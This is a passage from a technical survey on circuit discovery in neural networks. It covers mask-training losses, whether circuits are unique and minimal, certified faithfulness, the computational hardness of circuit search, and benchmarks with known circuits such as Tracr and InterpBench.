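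In Edge Pruning, r is the share of edges removed and t is a target that rises from zero during training. Gradient ascent adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to keep r close to t. In DiscoGP, ŷ is the full model's top answer, and CE is cross-entropy, which is lowest when the remainder gives every possible answer the same probability. In the third loss, d is the circuit's logit difference and M is a fixed margin. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP's three terms to speech models.

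The KL terms and DiscoGP's −log p_C(ŷ) term both concern the sufficiency claim. The KL terms penalize any difference between the circuit's output distribution and the model's, whereas DiscoGP's term depends only on the probability of the model's preferred answer, so the other probabilities can shift relative to each other. This may partly explain why Haider and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 6.69 for DiscoGP on IOI when Yu and colleagues had reported 0.020, though the two groups may also have computed it differently.

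The margin term concerns task performance, and it can make the circuit match the model less closely. In Haider and colleagues' comparison on IOI, their circuit had a higher logit difference than Edge Pruning's (5.0 against 3.6) but a higher KL divergence (0.47 against 0.17). The circuits also differ in size, so the margin term may not be the only cause.

DiscoGP's completeness term concerns necessity, but a mask can satisfy it by including edges that the model needs for almost any text, such as those into the first MLP block. On IOI, accuracy using only the edges outside the circuit was 49.2% for DiscoGP and 49.9% for Edge Pruning, close to the 50% expected by chance. Edge Pruning's loss has no completeness term, so DiscoGP's similar result is weak evidence that the term had any effect.

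The size penalties are irrelevant to all three claims. They favor small circuits, but a trained network may well use more edges than it needs. None of the losses compares internal variables with a proposed algorithm, so none directly tests a mechanism claim.

### From the information bottleneck to a trainable loss

IBCircuit's loss comes with a derivation from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data. The compressed version should retain as much information as possible about a target and as little as possible about everything else. The measure is mutual information, I(X; Y), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Bian and colleagues treat the circuit C as a random, noisy version of the full graph G and minimise

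−I(Y; C) + β I(G; C)

where Y is the model's output. Neither quantity can be computed exactly, so they derive bounds.

1. **The output term.** They give the lower bound I(Y; C) ≥ −average[KL(p, p_C) + H(p)], where H(p) is the entropy of the model's output on one example. H(p) doesn't depend on the circuit, so minimising the KL divergence maximises the bound. As printed, though, the right-hand side can never be positive and mutual information can never be negative, so the inequality is true of every circuit. The standard bound also adds the entropy of Y over the whole dataset. That is another constant, so the training is unaffected.
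2. **The compression term.** They use the upper bound I(G; C) ≤ KL(q(C|G), p(C)). Here q is the distribution of the noisy activations given the clean ones, and p(C) is a reference distribution chosen in advance. The bound holds for any reference, but it is loose if the reference is a poor match.
3. **Gaussian noise.** Each activation h becomes zh + (1 − z)ε, where the noise ε has the same mean μ and variance σ² as h has in the current batch. The reference is a Gaussian with that mean and variance. The cost of one component is then −log(1 − z) + ((1 − z)² − 1)/2 + z²(h − μ)²/(2σ²), which is zero for pure noise and grows without limit as z approaches 1. Adding these costs treats the components as independent, although later activations in a network depend on earlier ones.
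4. **The final formula.** Here the derivation goes wrong. It replaces a sum of logarithms with the logarithm of a sum, and a sum of squares with the square of a sum. The quantity inside the logarithm, A = −Σ(1 − z), is also negative, so the logarithm is undefined. If we reverse the sign, the terms in A are lowest when the values of 1 − z add up to 1. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, that means leaving almost every switch open.
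5. **Rounding.** They keep the components with the largest z, up to a chosen number.

The formula in step 4 is therefore not a bound on I(G; C). Bian and colleagues report that giving the term more weight produced smaller switch values, so their code may use the correct sum from step 3. On the year-completion task, replacing the term with a hard-concrete size penalty gave less faithful circuits, except when the circuits had fewer than 20 nodes. This supports using the term to train switches, whether or not the derivation is correct.

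IBCircuit also proves that, when the two terms are weighted equally, the objective limits how much information the circuit contains about irrelevant parts of the graph. The proof assumes that those parts are statistically independent of Y, and that C depends on them and on Y only through G. These assumptions have no causal content. In the OR network, A and B each carry all the information about Y, and so would a third copy of X that no later node uses as input. Mutual information can't distinguish this unused copy from A and B, but injecting noise can, because it is an intervention and noise in the unused copy doesn't affect the output. IBCircuit therefore provides the same kind of causal evidence as the other methods, which is that the output is preserved when the training procedure disturbs everything outside the circuit.

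### The two gates under a mask loss

The OR and AND gates show which circuits these losses favour. Put switches a and b on A and B, with clean values of 1 and corrupted values of 0. The nodes then take the values a and b. In the OR network the output falls short of its clean value by (1 − a)(1 − b), so a loss of fidelity plus size is

L = (1 − a)(1 − b) + λ(a + b)

For AND, the shortfall is 1 − ab. A simple completeness term adds κ times the output of the remainder, in which the nodes take the values 1 − a and 1 − b. The table gives the total loss for λ = 0.1 and κ = 0.5.

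| Circuit | OR, fidelity + size | OR, with completeness | AND, fidelity + size | AND, with completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| {A} or {B} | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| {A, B} | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When the loss includes only fidelity and size, {A} and {B} tie for the lowest loss in the OR network. Gradient descent changes a at the rate 1 − b − λ and b at the rate 1 − a − λ, so the gap between them grows at the rate a − b. A small initial lead for A therefore grows exponentially until A's switch is fully open and B's is closed. The starting values, or the random sampling of the switches, determine which copy is kept, and the circuit omits half of what the network uses. In real models too, different seeds give Edge Pruning masks that only partly overlap, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) obtains almost disjoint masks by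 changing the loss.

The completeness term makes {A, B} the best circuit for OR whenever κ is larger than λ. For AND, fidelity alone is enough to keep both components if λ is below 1/2. But the starting point also matters here, because switch *a* increases only while *b* is above λ. If both switches start almost closed, both will close completely. Edge Pruning reduces this risk by raising its target gradually, so that it requires few removals at first.

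In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version for gates that feed directly into the output. The smallest circuit with optimal faithfulness contains every input to an AND gate but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest circuit with optimal completeness instead contains every input to an OR gate but only one input to each AND gate. Both circuits contain all the inputs to a node that adds its inputs.

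Using both criteria keeps every input to every gate, but the resulting mask no longer shows which gates are AND and which are OR. Chen, Yang and colleagues distinguish them by running the search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. Edges found only with noising belong to AND gates, edges found only with denoising belong to OR gates, and edges found both times belong to sums. The two searches have to be equally selective, or some edges from sums will be misclassified.

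### What joint training gains

Joint training can find edges that scoring each edge separately misses. When both switches in the OR network are open, the fidelity loss has zero gradient for each, and EAP likewise gives each a score of zero. The size penalty then starts closing both switches. As B closes, A's gradient grows until it outweighs the penalty, so A stays open. The resulting circuit is sufficient but still incomplete, because it leaves out B.

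Edge Pruning's advantage is large on some real tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues tested circuits with 96.6% of the edges removed on held-out IOI examples from 30 sentence templates. The KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. With only one template the methods were much closer, perhaps because approximating each edge separately works well enough on a simple task. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't compare against EAP-IG, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain over EAP would also come from a better scoring method.

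Training switches is slower than computing scores. With 200 examples, Edge Pruning took about 46 minutes and EAP took 21 seconds. Edge Pruning still scales to larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, a code model with 3.9 million edges, it found a circuit of 1,041 edges that evaluated logical expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. Finding the circuit took around 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

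*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* uses attribution patching to select a promising subgraph, then prunes only within it. It reports a 46% speed-up with no loss of faithfulness. The first stage could still discard both inputs to an OR gate, and the second stage could not restore them.

### Circuits that work only under ablation

A more serious problem is that choosing a mask is a form of training. According to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, a large enough network with random weights already contains subnetworks that perform a task well. A search over masks might therefore find a working solution that the intact model doesn't use. Haider and colleagues raise this concern about zero and mean ablation, which push activations away from their normal values. They consider corrupted activations safer because these favour the wrong answer. That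 makes an accidental solution less likely, but the optimiser can still choose from an enormous number of masks.

Yu and colleagues instead prefer zero ablation, because corrupted activations outside a circuit may help it produce the answer. On IOI, the clean and corrupted values of an edge had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This doesn't prove that the corrupted values retain the information needed for the answer, since the small difference could be the part that matters, but they probably retain many other things that the model computes about the sentence. Zero ablation removes this support, at a greater risk of selecting a solution that exists only in the damaged network.

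Bhaskar and colleagues tested how well their circuits represent the full model by removing each circuit edge separately from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the effects. On four tasks, every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, and the two effects were almost proportional. This is good evidence that the circuits include edges the model relies on. But some edges mattered only in the circuit. In the OR network, for example, A matters in the circuit {A} but not in the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that one possible explanation is that the circuits lack backup components present in the model. They recommend checking any insight from a circuit on the full model.

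### Training the model to have a small circuit

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) changes the model until a small circuit is sufficient. Each round ranks the circuit's edges with a version of EAP-IG and cuts up to 30% of them. It then trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, to reproduce the original model's output distribution through the remaining edges. The method keeps the cut only if task accuracy stays within 0.05 of the full graph's and perplexity on unrelated text (a measure of how badly the model predicts that text) rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, it restores the previous state and tries a smaller cut.

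Across four tasks and eight models, the condensed circuits were smaller in 30 of 32 cases than those EAP-IG found in the frozen model, by an average factor of 8.1. Running the same search without training the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights. Training the switches and adapter together, without the gradual rounds, was much less reliable and found no circuit that met both requirements in 20 cases.

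Nineteen of the circuits had at most 13 edges, few enough for Senthil Kumar to test every subset of each. Eleven of them contained no smaller subset that was still faithful. In the other eight, the search had stopped too early, in the worst case keeping 12 edges when 3 were enough.

These results are about the adapted model. In the OR network, training could strengthen the path through A and make B irrelevant. {A} would then correctly describe the adapted network but not the original. To discourage this, Senthil Kumar trains on the original model's outputs instead of the correct answers, but acknowledges that matching outputs does not constrain the internal computation.

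The evidence that the condensed circuits describe the original models is mixed. The circuits matched the original models' answers on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and nearly all their edges already ranked highly in the original models. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which are in Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit. It omits three of the eight Backup Name Movers. Senthil Kumar also swapped the signal that the S-Inhibition Heads are supposed to carry, using the same edges in each network. The answer changed as Wang and colleagues' algorithm predicts in 93% of cases for the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% for the unmodified model. The original model may send some of that signal along edges that condensation made unnecessary.

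## What can be proved about whether a circuit is unique

A circuit that passes a test may be one of several that would. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available kind of evidence allows only one value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to explanations of networks, using three ingredients:

- a collection of questions about the network, such as "what is the output if we set node A to 1?", with a weight μ on each
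- a set ℰ of admissible explanations, such as all subgraphs
- a measure D of the error between an explanation's answer and the network's

The risk of an explanation e is its average error:

L(e) = average over questions q drawn from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The task is identifiable if only one explanation in ℰ has the lowest risk. Researchers may also decide in advance to ignore some differences, such as the numbering of the parts, and require uniqueness only up to those differences.

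Faithfulness fits this scheme if the explanations are subgraphs, each question is what the network outputs when everything outside the subgraph is ablated, and the error is, for example, the KL divergence. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L when the questions are about the results of swaps and each answer is either right or wrong.

Testing on more prompts gives a better estimate of each explanation's risk, but it does not make a task identifiable, because no amount of data will separate two explanations with the same true risk. This matters most to people who believe that a network has one true algorithm, because they need evidence that rules out the alternatives.

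### The proof for the OR network

In the OR network, A and B both copy the input X, and the output is A OR B. Suppose X is 1 with probability p, where 0 < p < 1. The possible circuits are the empty one, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. Each predicts the output by setting the nodes outside it to 0, so intervening on those nodes does not change its prediction.

Suppose first that we judge a circuit only by whether it matches the network's output on each input. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all output X, so their risk is 0. The empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever X = 1, so its risk is p. Three circuits tie for the lowest risk, so faithfulness does not identify a unique circuit.

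Choosing the smallest faithful circuit rules out {A, B} but leaves both {A} and {B}. Swapping the names of A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that depends only on the network gives both circuits the same value. A method that returns just one of them must have chosen it for some other reason, such as the order of testing or the random seed.

We now add questions in which we fix the value of one node. The table gives the network's output and each circuit's prediction.

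| Intervention | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

When A is set to 1, {B} is wrong whenever X = 0, so its risk is at least (1 − p) times the weight on that question. By symmetry, {A} has a positive risk too. {A, B} is always right, so it alone now has the lowest risk. Interventions on A alone would have been enough, since {A} fails when A is set to 0. Setting A to 1 when X = 0 is the same operation as restoring its clean value in a corrupted run.

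Minimality becomes more useful once the test includes these questions. Suppose we add a third copy of X that no later node takes as input. {A, B} still correctly predicts the effect of every intervention, and so does the larger circuit that includes the unused copy. Choosing the smaller circuit now removes only the copy that has no effect.

More generally, if at least one explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that do. But single-node interventions aren't always enough to shrink it to one. Suppose a network has five copies of X and outputs 1 if at least three of them are 1. A circuit with any four of the copies correctly predicts the result of setting any one node, so five smaller circuits do as well as the full set. Setting two nodes to 0 rules out the four-node circuits that contain both. When X = 1, the network still has three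 1s and outputs 1, while those circuits have only two and output 0.

We know which nodes to combine here because we designed the network. In a language model, a redundant pathway may matter only on some prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right interventions as an open problem and recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit until someone finds them. For the OR network under plain faithfulness, we would report that either pathway is sufficient rather than present {A} as the circuit.

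### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Most search methods guarantee only the weaker notions of a "minimal" circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four such notions, the weakest of which comes from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025). All four assume a yes-or-no test of whether a circuit is faithful.

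Their example has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six nodes, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x₂ on every input when the nodes outside it are set to 0. The last column counts the circuits in this network that meet each definition.

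| Notion | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | All six nodes | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller part of it is faithful | {v₂, v₄} | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer components | {v₁} | 1 |

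Each example fails the next requirement. The full set of six isn't locally minimal because v₆ does nothing. {v₁, v₂, v₃} isn't subset-minimal because we can remove v₂ and v₃ together. {v₂, v₄} isn't cardinally minimal because {v₁} is smaller. (Hadad and colleagues themselves give {v₁, …, v₅} as the quasi-minimal example, but by their definitions that circuit is also locally minimal.)

Greedy search, such as ACDC, tests each component of the full network once and removes it if the rest is still faithful. One pass guarantees only that the search reaches a quasi-minimal circuit at some point. Repeating the passes until no more components can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components. In the XOR network, greedy search returns five nodes, although one would be enough. Whatever order it tests the nodes in, it removes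 only v₆, because removing any one of the other five changes the output.

If the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, one pass of greedy search is enough to reach a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the search returned C, but a smaller part of it, C′, was also faithful. Take a component that is in C but not in C′. When the search tested removing that component, the remaining components included all of C′, so by monotonicity they were faithful and the search would have removed the component. This contradicts its being in C.

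Faithfulness isn't monotonic in the XOR network, since {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} is not. Real circuits can behave the same way. On IOI, adding the backup heads and the heads that push against the correct answer widened the gap between the circuit and the full model. EAP and similar methods don't guarantee even local minimality, because they keep the highest-scoring edges without testing the effect of removing each one from the circuit. A researcher could get that guarantee by running greedy passes on their output.

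None of the four notions guarantees uniqueness. The OR network has two cardinally minimal circuits under zero ablation, {A} and {B}. The XOR network has only one, {v₁}, but being unique doesn't make it a good account of the network, because ablating any of v₂ to v₅ in the intact network changes the output on some inputs, and a circuit containing only v₁ predicts no change.

### Certifying agreement over a whole region

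Researchers usually measure faithfulness on a finite sample of inputs, so a circuit could fail on an input just beside one they tried. Hadad and colleagues use neural network verification, which proves statements about every input in a continuous region. They certify two properties of a circuit C in a network G:

- **Input robustness.** C's output stays within a tolerance δ of G's for every input within a set distance of some chosen examples. The components outside C have fixed values.
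- **Patching robustness.** On the chosen examples, C's output stays within δ of G's whichever input from a continuous region supplies the values of the components outside C.

The check for input robustness joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, then searches the region for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than δ. It computes upper and lower bounds on the outputs and splits the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose. If the bounds rule out any such input, the outputs differ by at most δ throughout the region. For patching robustness, the circuit and the network receive separate inputs, and the components outside the circuit take their values from the network's run.

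The experiments used four small vision models, with a batch of three images for each search. The sampled search tested faithfulness only on those images, while the certified search removed a component only if the verifier could prove that the circuit stayed input-robust. The table shows how often the sampled circuits were robust, with average circuit sizes and times.

| Task | Components in the model | Sampled circuits that were robust | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Time, certified |
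|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the certified circuits were robust, as certification guarantees. It is more informative that the sampled circuits often failed, and that few extra components were needed to prevent this. Certification took much longer, though, while the sampled search took under half a second. Patching gave similar results, with between 33% and 63% of the circuits found using zero or mean ablation being robust to other patched values. On CIFAR-10, the circuits in that experiment kept about 65 of the 72 filters with or without certification, so they are little help in locating the computation.

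Certifying both properties together can make the faithfulness test monotonic. Suppose the region that supplies patched values includes the region of inputs. A component added to the circuit then takes its value on the current input, which was already one of the values it could have received as a patch. The worst case can't get worse, so the larger circuit is still faithful. But the proof needs the reachable activations to be closed under concatenation, meaning that if we take some components' values from one input and the rest from another, a single input in the region must produce the combination. This condition is hard to meet for any network with redundant components. The OR network violates it, since no input gives A = 1 and B = 0.

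For monotonic tests, Hadad and colleagues can also find a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set, so the size of the smallest set that meets this condition is a lower bound. On MNIST, with blocking sets of up to three neurons, some of the greedy circuits matched this bound.

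A certificate of this kind proves that one circuit agrees with the network over a region, but not that it is the only circuit that does. Patching robustness does exclude {A} in the OR network, because {A} gives the wrong output when X = 0 and B is patched to 1. But in the network that takes a majority vote over five copies of X, any three copies give the right output for every input and every patched value, because they outvote the other two. The network therefore has ten circuits that pass both tests everywhere, all of the smallest possible size.

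The certificates also cover only small regions around chosen images, and none of the models is a transformer. Hadad and colleagues describe transformers as a major challenge for current verifiers.

### A theorem about rival circuits

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues argue that we should expect large models to have several faithful circuits with little in common. Their theorem treats each attention head and each MLP block as adding one term to the residual stream, and a circuit as a choice of which terms to keep. GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 such terms, which they call edges. The usual graph is much finer, with about 32,000 edges.

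The theorem relies on two main assumptions:

1. **Local linearity.** Each kept edge e changes the logits on prompt x by a fixed amount Jₑ(x), and the effect of a circuit is the sum of these amounts, up to a small error η.
2. **Margin.** On every prompt, the full model's top answer leads the runner-up by at least γ. Shifting every logit by less than γ/2 then can't change the answer.

The argument is about subset sums. For each edge, write its effects on all the logits for all the prompts as one long list of D numbers. The effect of a circuit is the sum of the lists of its edges. If no entry is larger than B and the circuit has s edges, every entry of the sum lies between −sB and sB. Divide this range into steps of size δ. The possible sums then fall into at most

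K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

cells. With E edges to choose from, there are "E choose s" circuits of size s. If this number is larger than K, at least two circuits must share a cell, so their effects differ by at most δ on every logit. To get two circuits with little overlap, the average cell has to contain more circuits than could overlap heavily with any given one.

The next step of the proof has a gap. It goes from the two circuits agreeing with each other to both being close to the full model, which doesn't follow from the cell argument. Suppose three heads add 3, 2 and 1 to the correct answer's score. The circuit with only the first head and the circuit with the other two both add 3, but the full model adds 6. The formal version of the margin assumption fills the gap by requiring every pruned circuit's logits to be within δ of the full model's, but this assumes the faithfulness that the theorem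 is supposed to establish. The theorem also assumes that two edge sets with low overlap and matching effects exist. It then shows that both circuits in such a pair preserve the model's accuracy, but it doesn't show that there are many such pairs.

The counting condition that would guarantee the pair is hard to satisfy because K grows exponentially with D, the number of prompts times the number of logits. Even with only two cells per entry, D would have to be below 156 for GPT-2 small, because the model has only 2^156 circuits at this level of detail. For circuits of 20 edges whose individual effects are at most δ, each entry has 41 cells, and the condition for any shared cell already fails at D = 16. Requiring a Jaccard overlap of at most 10% makes the condition stricter still. About 24% of all 20-edge circuits overlap more than that with any given one, so the condition allows at most four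 cells in total, while a single logit on a single prompt already has 41.

Local linearity is also doubtful. Removing most of a model is a large change, and the interactions between components can be far stronger than their individual curvature, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang found for attention heads. The proof leaves out layer normalisation. Its linear model also excludes the OR gate, where the effect of A depends on B, so the proof doesn't cover backup heads, the best-documented form of redundancy. The margin assumption is more plausible for an easy task such as IOI, but the language model gets 0.7% of Wang and colleagues' examples wrong, so its margin on some prompts is probably tiny.

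These problems don't show that rival circuits are rare. The counting condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Chen and colleagues find almost disjoint circuits in experiments. But the case for rival circuits in trained models depends on those experiments, and the proof adds little.

### How hard the search is

Even if a network has a unique smallest circuit, finding it may take too long. Adolfi and colleagues study this problem for multi-layer perceptrons, where they define a circuit as a set of neurons and set all the others to zero. Their results are about the worst case, and the ones that rule out an efficient algorithm all depend on an unproved assumption from complexity theory. "Efficient" means that the running time grows polynomially with the size of the network, except in the second row.

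| Problem | Complexity | No efficient algorithm unless |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of at most u neurons that is sufficient on one input | NP-complete | P = NP |
| The same, when quantities such as depth, weights and circuit size are small | W[1]-hard | FPT = W[1] |
| The same as the first row, but for all possible inputs | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P = NP |
| Count the sufficient circuits for one input | #P-complete | FP = #P |
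| Find a quasi-minimal circuit for one input | Polynomial time | (an efficient algorithm exists) |

P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP those whose solutions it can check quickly. In the second row, an algorithm counts as efficient even if it takes exponential time in the small quantities, as long as its running time is polynomial in everything else. FPT is the class of problems that have such an algorithm. The lack of one here means that the problem stays hard even for shallow networks and small circuits. If FP = #P, a computer could quickly count the solutions to any problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

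The one-input problem can be translated efficiently into SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, for which good solvers exist. The version that covers all possible inputs cannot be translated this way unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ. Adolfi and colleagues use this difference to help explain why a circuit may look faithful on a dataset but fail on other inputs.

The counting result is the most relevant to uniqueness, since an exact count would show whether a second circuit exists. It doesn't prove that checking for a second circuit is equally hard, because that check requires less information than a full count. Checking for backups is also hard in general. Deciding whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. But some algorithms scale well when the group is small, so a researcher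 could test a handful of suspected backups exhaustively.

ACDC, EAP and mask training with a fixed number of steps all run in polynomial time, so none of them can solve the NP-complete problems in every case unless P = NP. How well they do on trained networks remains open, because those networks may have structure that makes the problem easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the mixed record of current methods counts against this possibility. The matches between greedy circuits and the lower bound on MNIST are weak evidence for it, from a model with only 31 neurons. Hardness is also separate from identifiability, since all the circuits in the OR network are easy to list but still tie.

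### An assumption that gives uniqueness

Some stronger assumptions do lead to a unique answer. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) use measurements of low-level variables, such as neurons, to look for a smaller causal model that summarises those variables. They assume that neurons influence each other only through a few hidden factors. Each factor is computed from some neurons and affects others, so it acts as an intermediate variable in an algorithm.

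They first prove that the factors form a causal abstraction of the neurons, so the factor model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on neurons. This doesn't settle whether the data determine the factors, since one factor could often be split into two without changing anything at the neuron level.

Their solution is the anchor assumption. Every factor must have at least one neuron that feeds only that factor, and at least one neuron that only that factor feeds. For example, suppose factor P affects neurons 4 and 5, and factor Q affects neurons 5 and 6. Neuron 1 feeds only P, neuron 2 feeds only Q, and neuron 3 feeds both. Without seeing the factors, we would observe these connections:

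| Neuron | Affects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 5, 6 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6 |

The rows for neurons 1 and 2 are minimal, meaning that no other non-empty row is a strict subset of either. Each shows exactly what one factor affects. The row for neuron 3 is the union of these two, so it doesn't require a third factor. We can also work backwards to find each factor's inputs. Neuron 4 is affected by neurons 1 and 3, which are the inputs to P, and neuron 6 is affected by neurons 2 and 3, which are the inputs to Q. Saulus and colleagues prove that anchors always allow this reconstruction. The connections between neurons then determine the factors and their links uniquely, except for the order in which we number the factors.

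The values of the factors are less certain, because any invertible relabelling of a factor's values works equally well if later mechanisms undo it. If each factor is a linear function of its inputs plus a constant, and can take any real value, the only relabellings that work are rescaling and shifting.

In simulations that met the assumptions, the method recovered the factors well but not perfectly. Across 13 settings in which a linear match was possible, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83. In the settings with full controls, deliberately mixing the true factors still gave correlations of 0.64 to 0.70, so 0.83 is a smaller improvement than it may seem. Saulus and colleagues trained 60 models for each simulated network and kept the one that fitted held-out data best, so a single run could do worse. They also applied the method to five small networks trained to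 recognise multiples of 6, but nobody knows those networks' correct factors in advance.

The theorem doesn't transfer directly to circuit discovery. It recovers a model of intermediate variables and requires the true connections between neurons, whereas a circuit search discards connections that the network has. Recovering those connections from data requires further assumptions, including one that causal researchers also call faithfulness: if two variables are statistically independent once we know some others, the causal graph must imply it. The OR network violates this assumption because A directly affects the output, yet gives no further information about it once we know B. Copies of the same information, which make circuits non-unique, can therefore also violate an assumption needed to prove uniqueness this way.

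The anchor assumption is plausible if some neurons in a network contribute to only one concept. But the training procedure requires its solution to have anchors, so finding them in the learned model is not evidence that the network has them.

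## Tests on networks whose circuit is known

To test whether a search method returns the right circuit, researchers need a network whose circuit they already know. There is no established way to determine a language model's true circuit, so they choose an algorithm, build a small network that runs it, and apply the search methods as if the algorithm were unknown.

### Compiling a program into weights

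*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) introduced a compiler of the same name that turns a short program written in the language RASP into the weights of a transformer. RASP's operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each token position separately, like an MLP block. A select-aggregate operation picks out some positions and averages their values, like an attention head.

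One of their programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". On the input "xacx", the first operation marks each "x", giving 1, 0, 0, 1. The second averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. List the values that each operation can output.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP block or an attention head, using hand-built templates.
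4. Assign these blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses.
6. Convert the result into weight matrices.

The finished network for the "x" program has two attention layers and two MLP layers, but only the first MLP layer and the second attention layer do anything. The correct circuit follows directly from the program.

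Circuits in compiled networks are too easy to find. The unused components output zero on every input, so corrupting the prompt doesn't change their output, and any method based on patching gives them a score of zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, and that each feature has its own dimensions, whereas features in ordinary networks often overlap.

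One remedy is to compress the compiled network by gradient descent. Lindner and colleagues tried this with a program that sorts numbers. They trained a projection into fewer dimensions to reproduce every layer's output as well as the final answer. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It seemed to store each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the compiled network used a separate dimension for each possible position. The program therefore no longer described the compressed network exactly.

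### Training a network to respond as the program does

Gupta and colleagues instead train a new network to respond to interventions in the same way as the compiled one. They first pair each head or MLP block that the program uses with one in the same layer of the new network. The new network has up to four heads per layer, more than most programs need, so some heads fall outside the circuit. Training then repeats three steps, each with its own update to the weights, for pairs of inputs b and s:

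1. Choose one of the program's variables. Run the compiled network on b, but with this variable's value from s. Make the same swap in the paired part of the new network, and penalise any difference between the two outputs.
2. Choose a component of the new network that has no counterpart in the program. Run the new network on b, but with this component's activation from s, and penalise any departure from the correct answer for b.
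3. Run the new network on b without any intervention, and penalise errors.

The first and third steps come from an earlier method, interchange intervention training. When Gupta and colleagues left out the second step, components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. With all three steps, they trained until both kinds of swap gave the required output on every validation example.

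InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Their weights look much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than compiled weights do. For the "x" program, the KL divergence between the InterpBench network's weight distribution and that of an ordinarily trained network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled network.

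Gupta and colleagues also tested 16 of the networks with other interventions. Replacing the value of a component outside the circuit with its value on another input changed the answer at most 9% of the time, and usually never did. But setting such a component to zero (zero ablation) changed the answer on every example in the worst case. Training allows this because a component outside the circuit can output a constant that later components need, and zero ablation removes that constant while swapping values between inputs leaves it unchanged.

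Even the correct circuit can do badly on a faithfulness test. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average activations, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. They suggest that ablating so many components at once produces activations unlike any the network normally has. Another possible cause is that the second training step swaps only one outside component at a time. If two outside components back each other up, swapping either one alone could have no effect, as with noising A or B in the OR network. For the 69 networks they added later, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random selection of outside components together to discourage such backups.

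### How many of the known edges the methods find

The usual measure here is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. Random scores should give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

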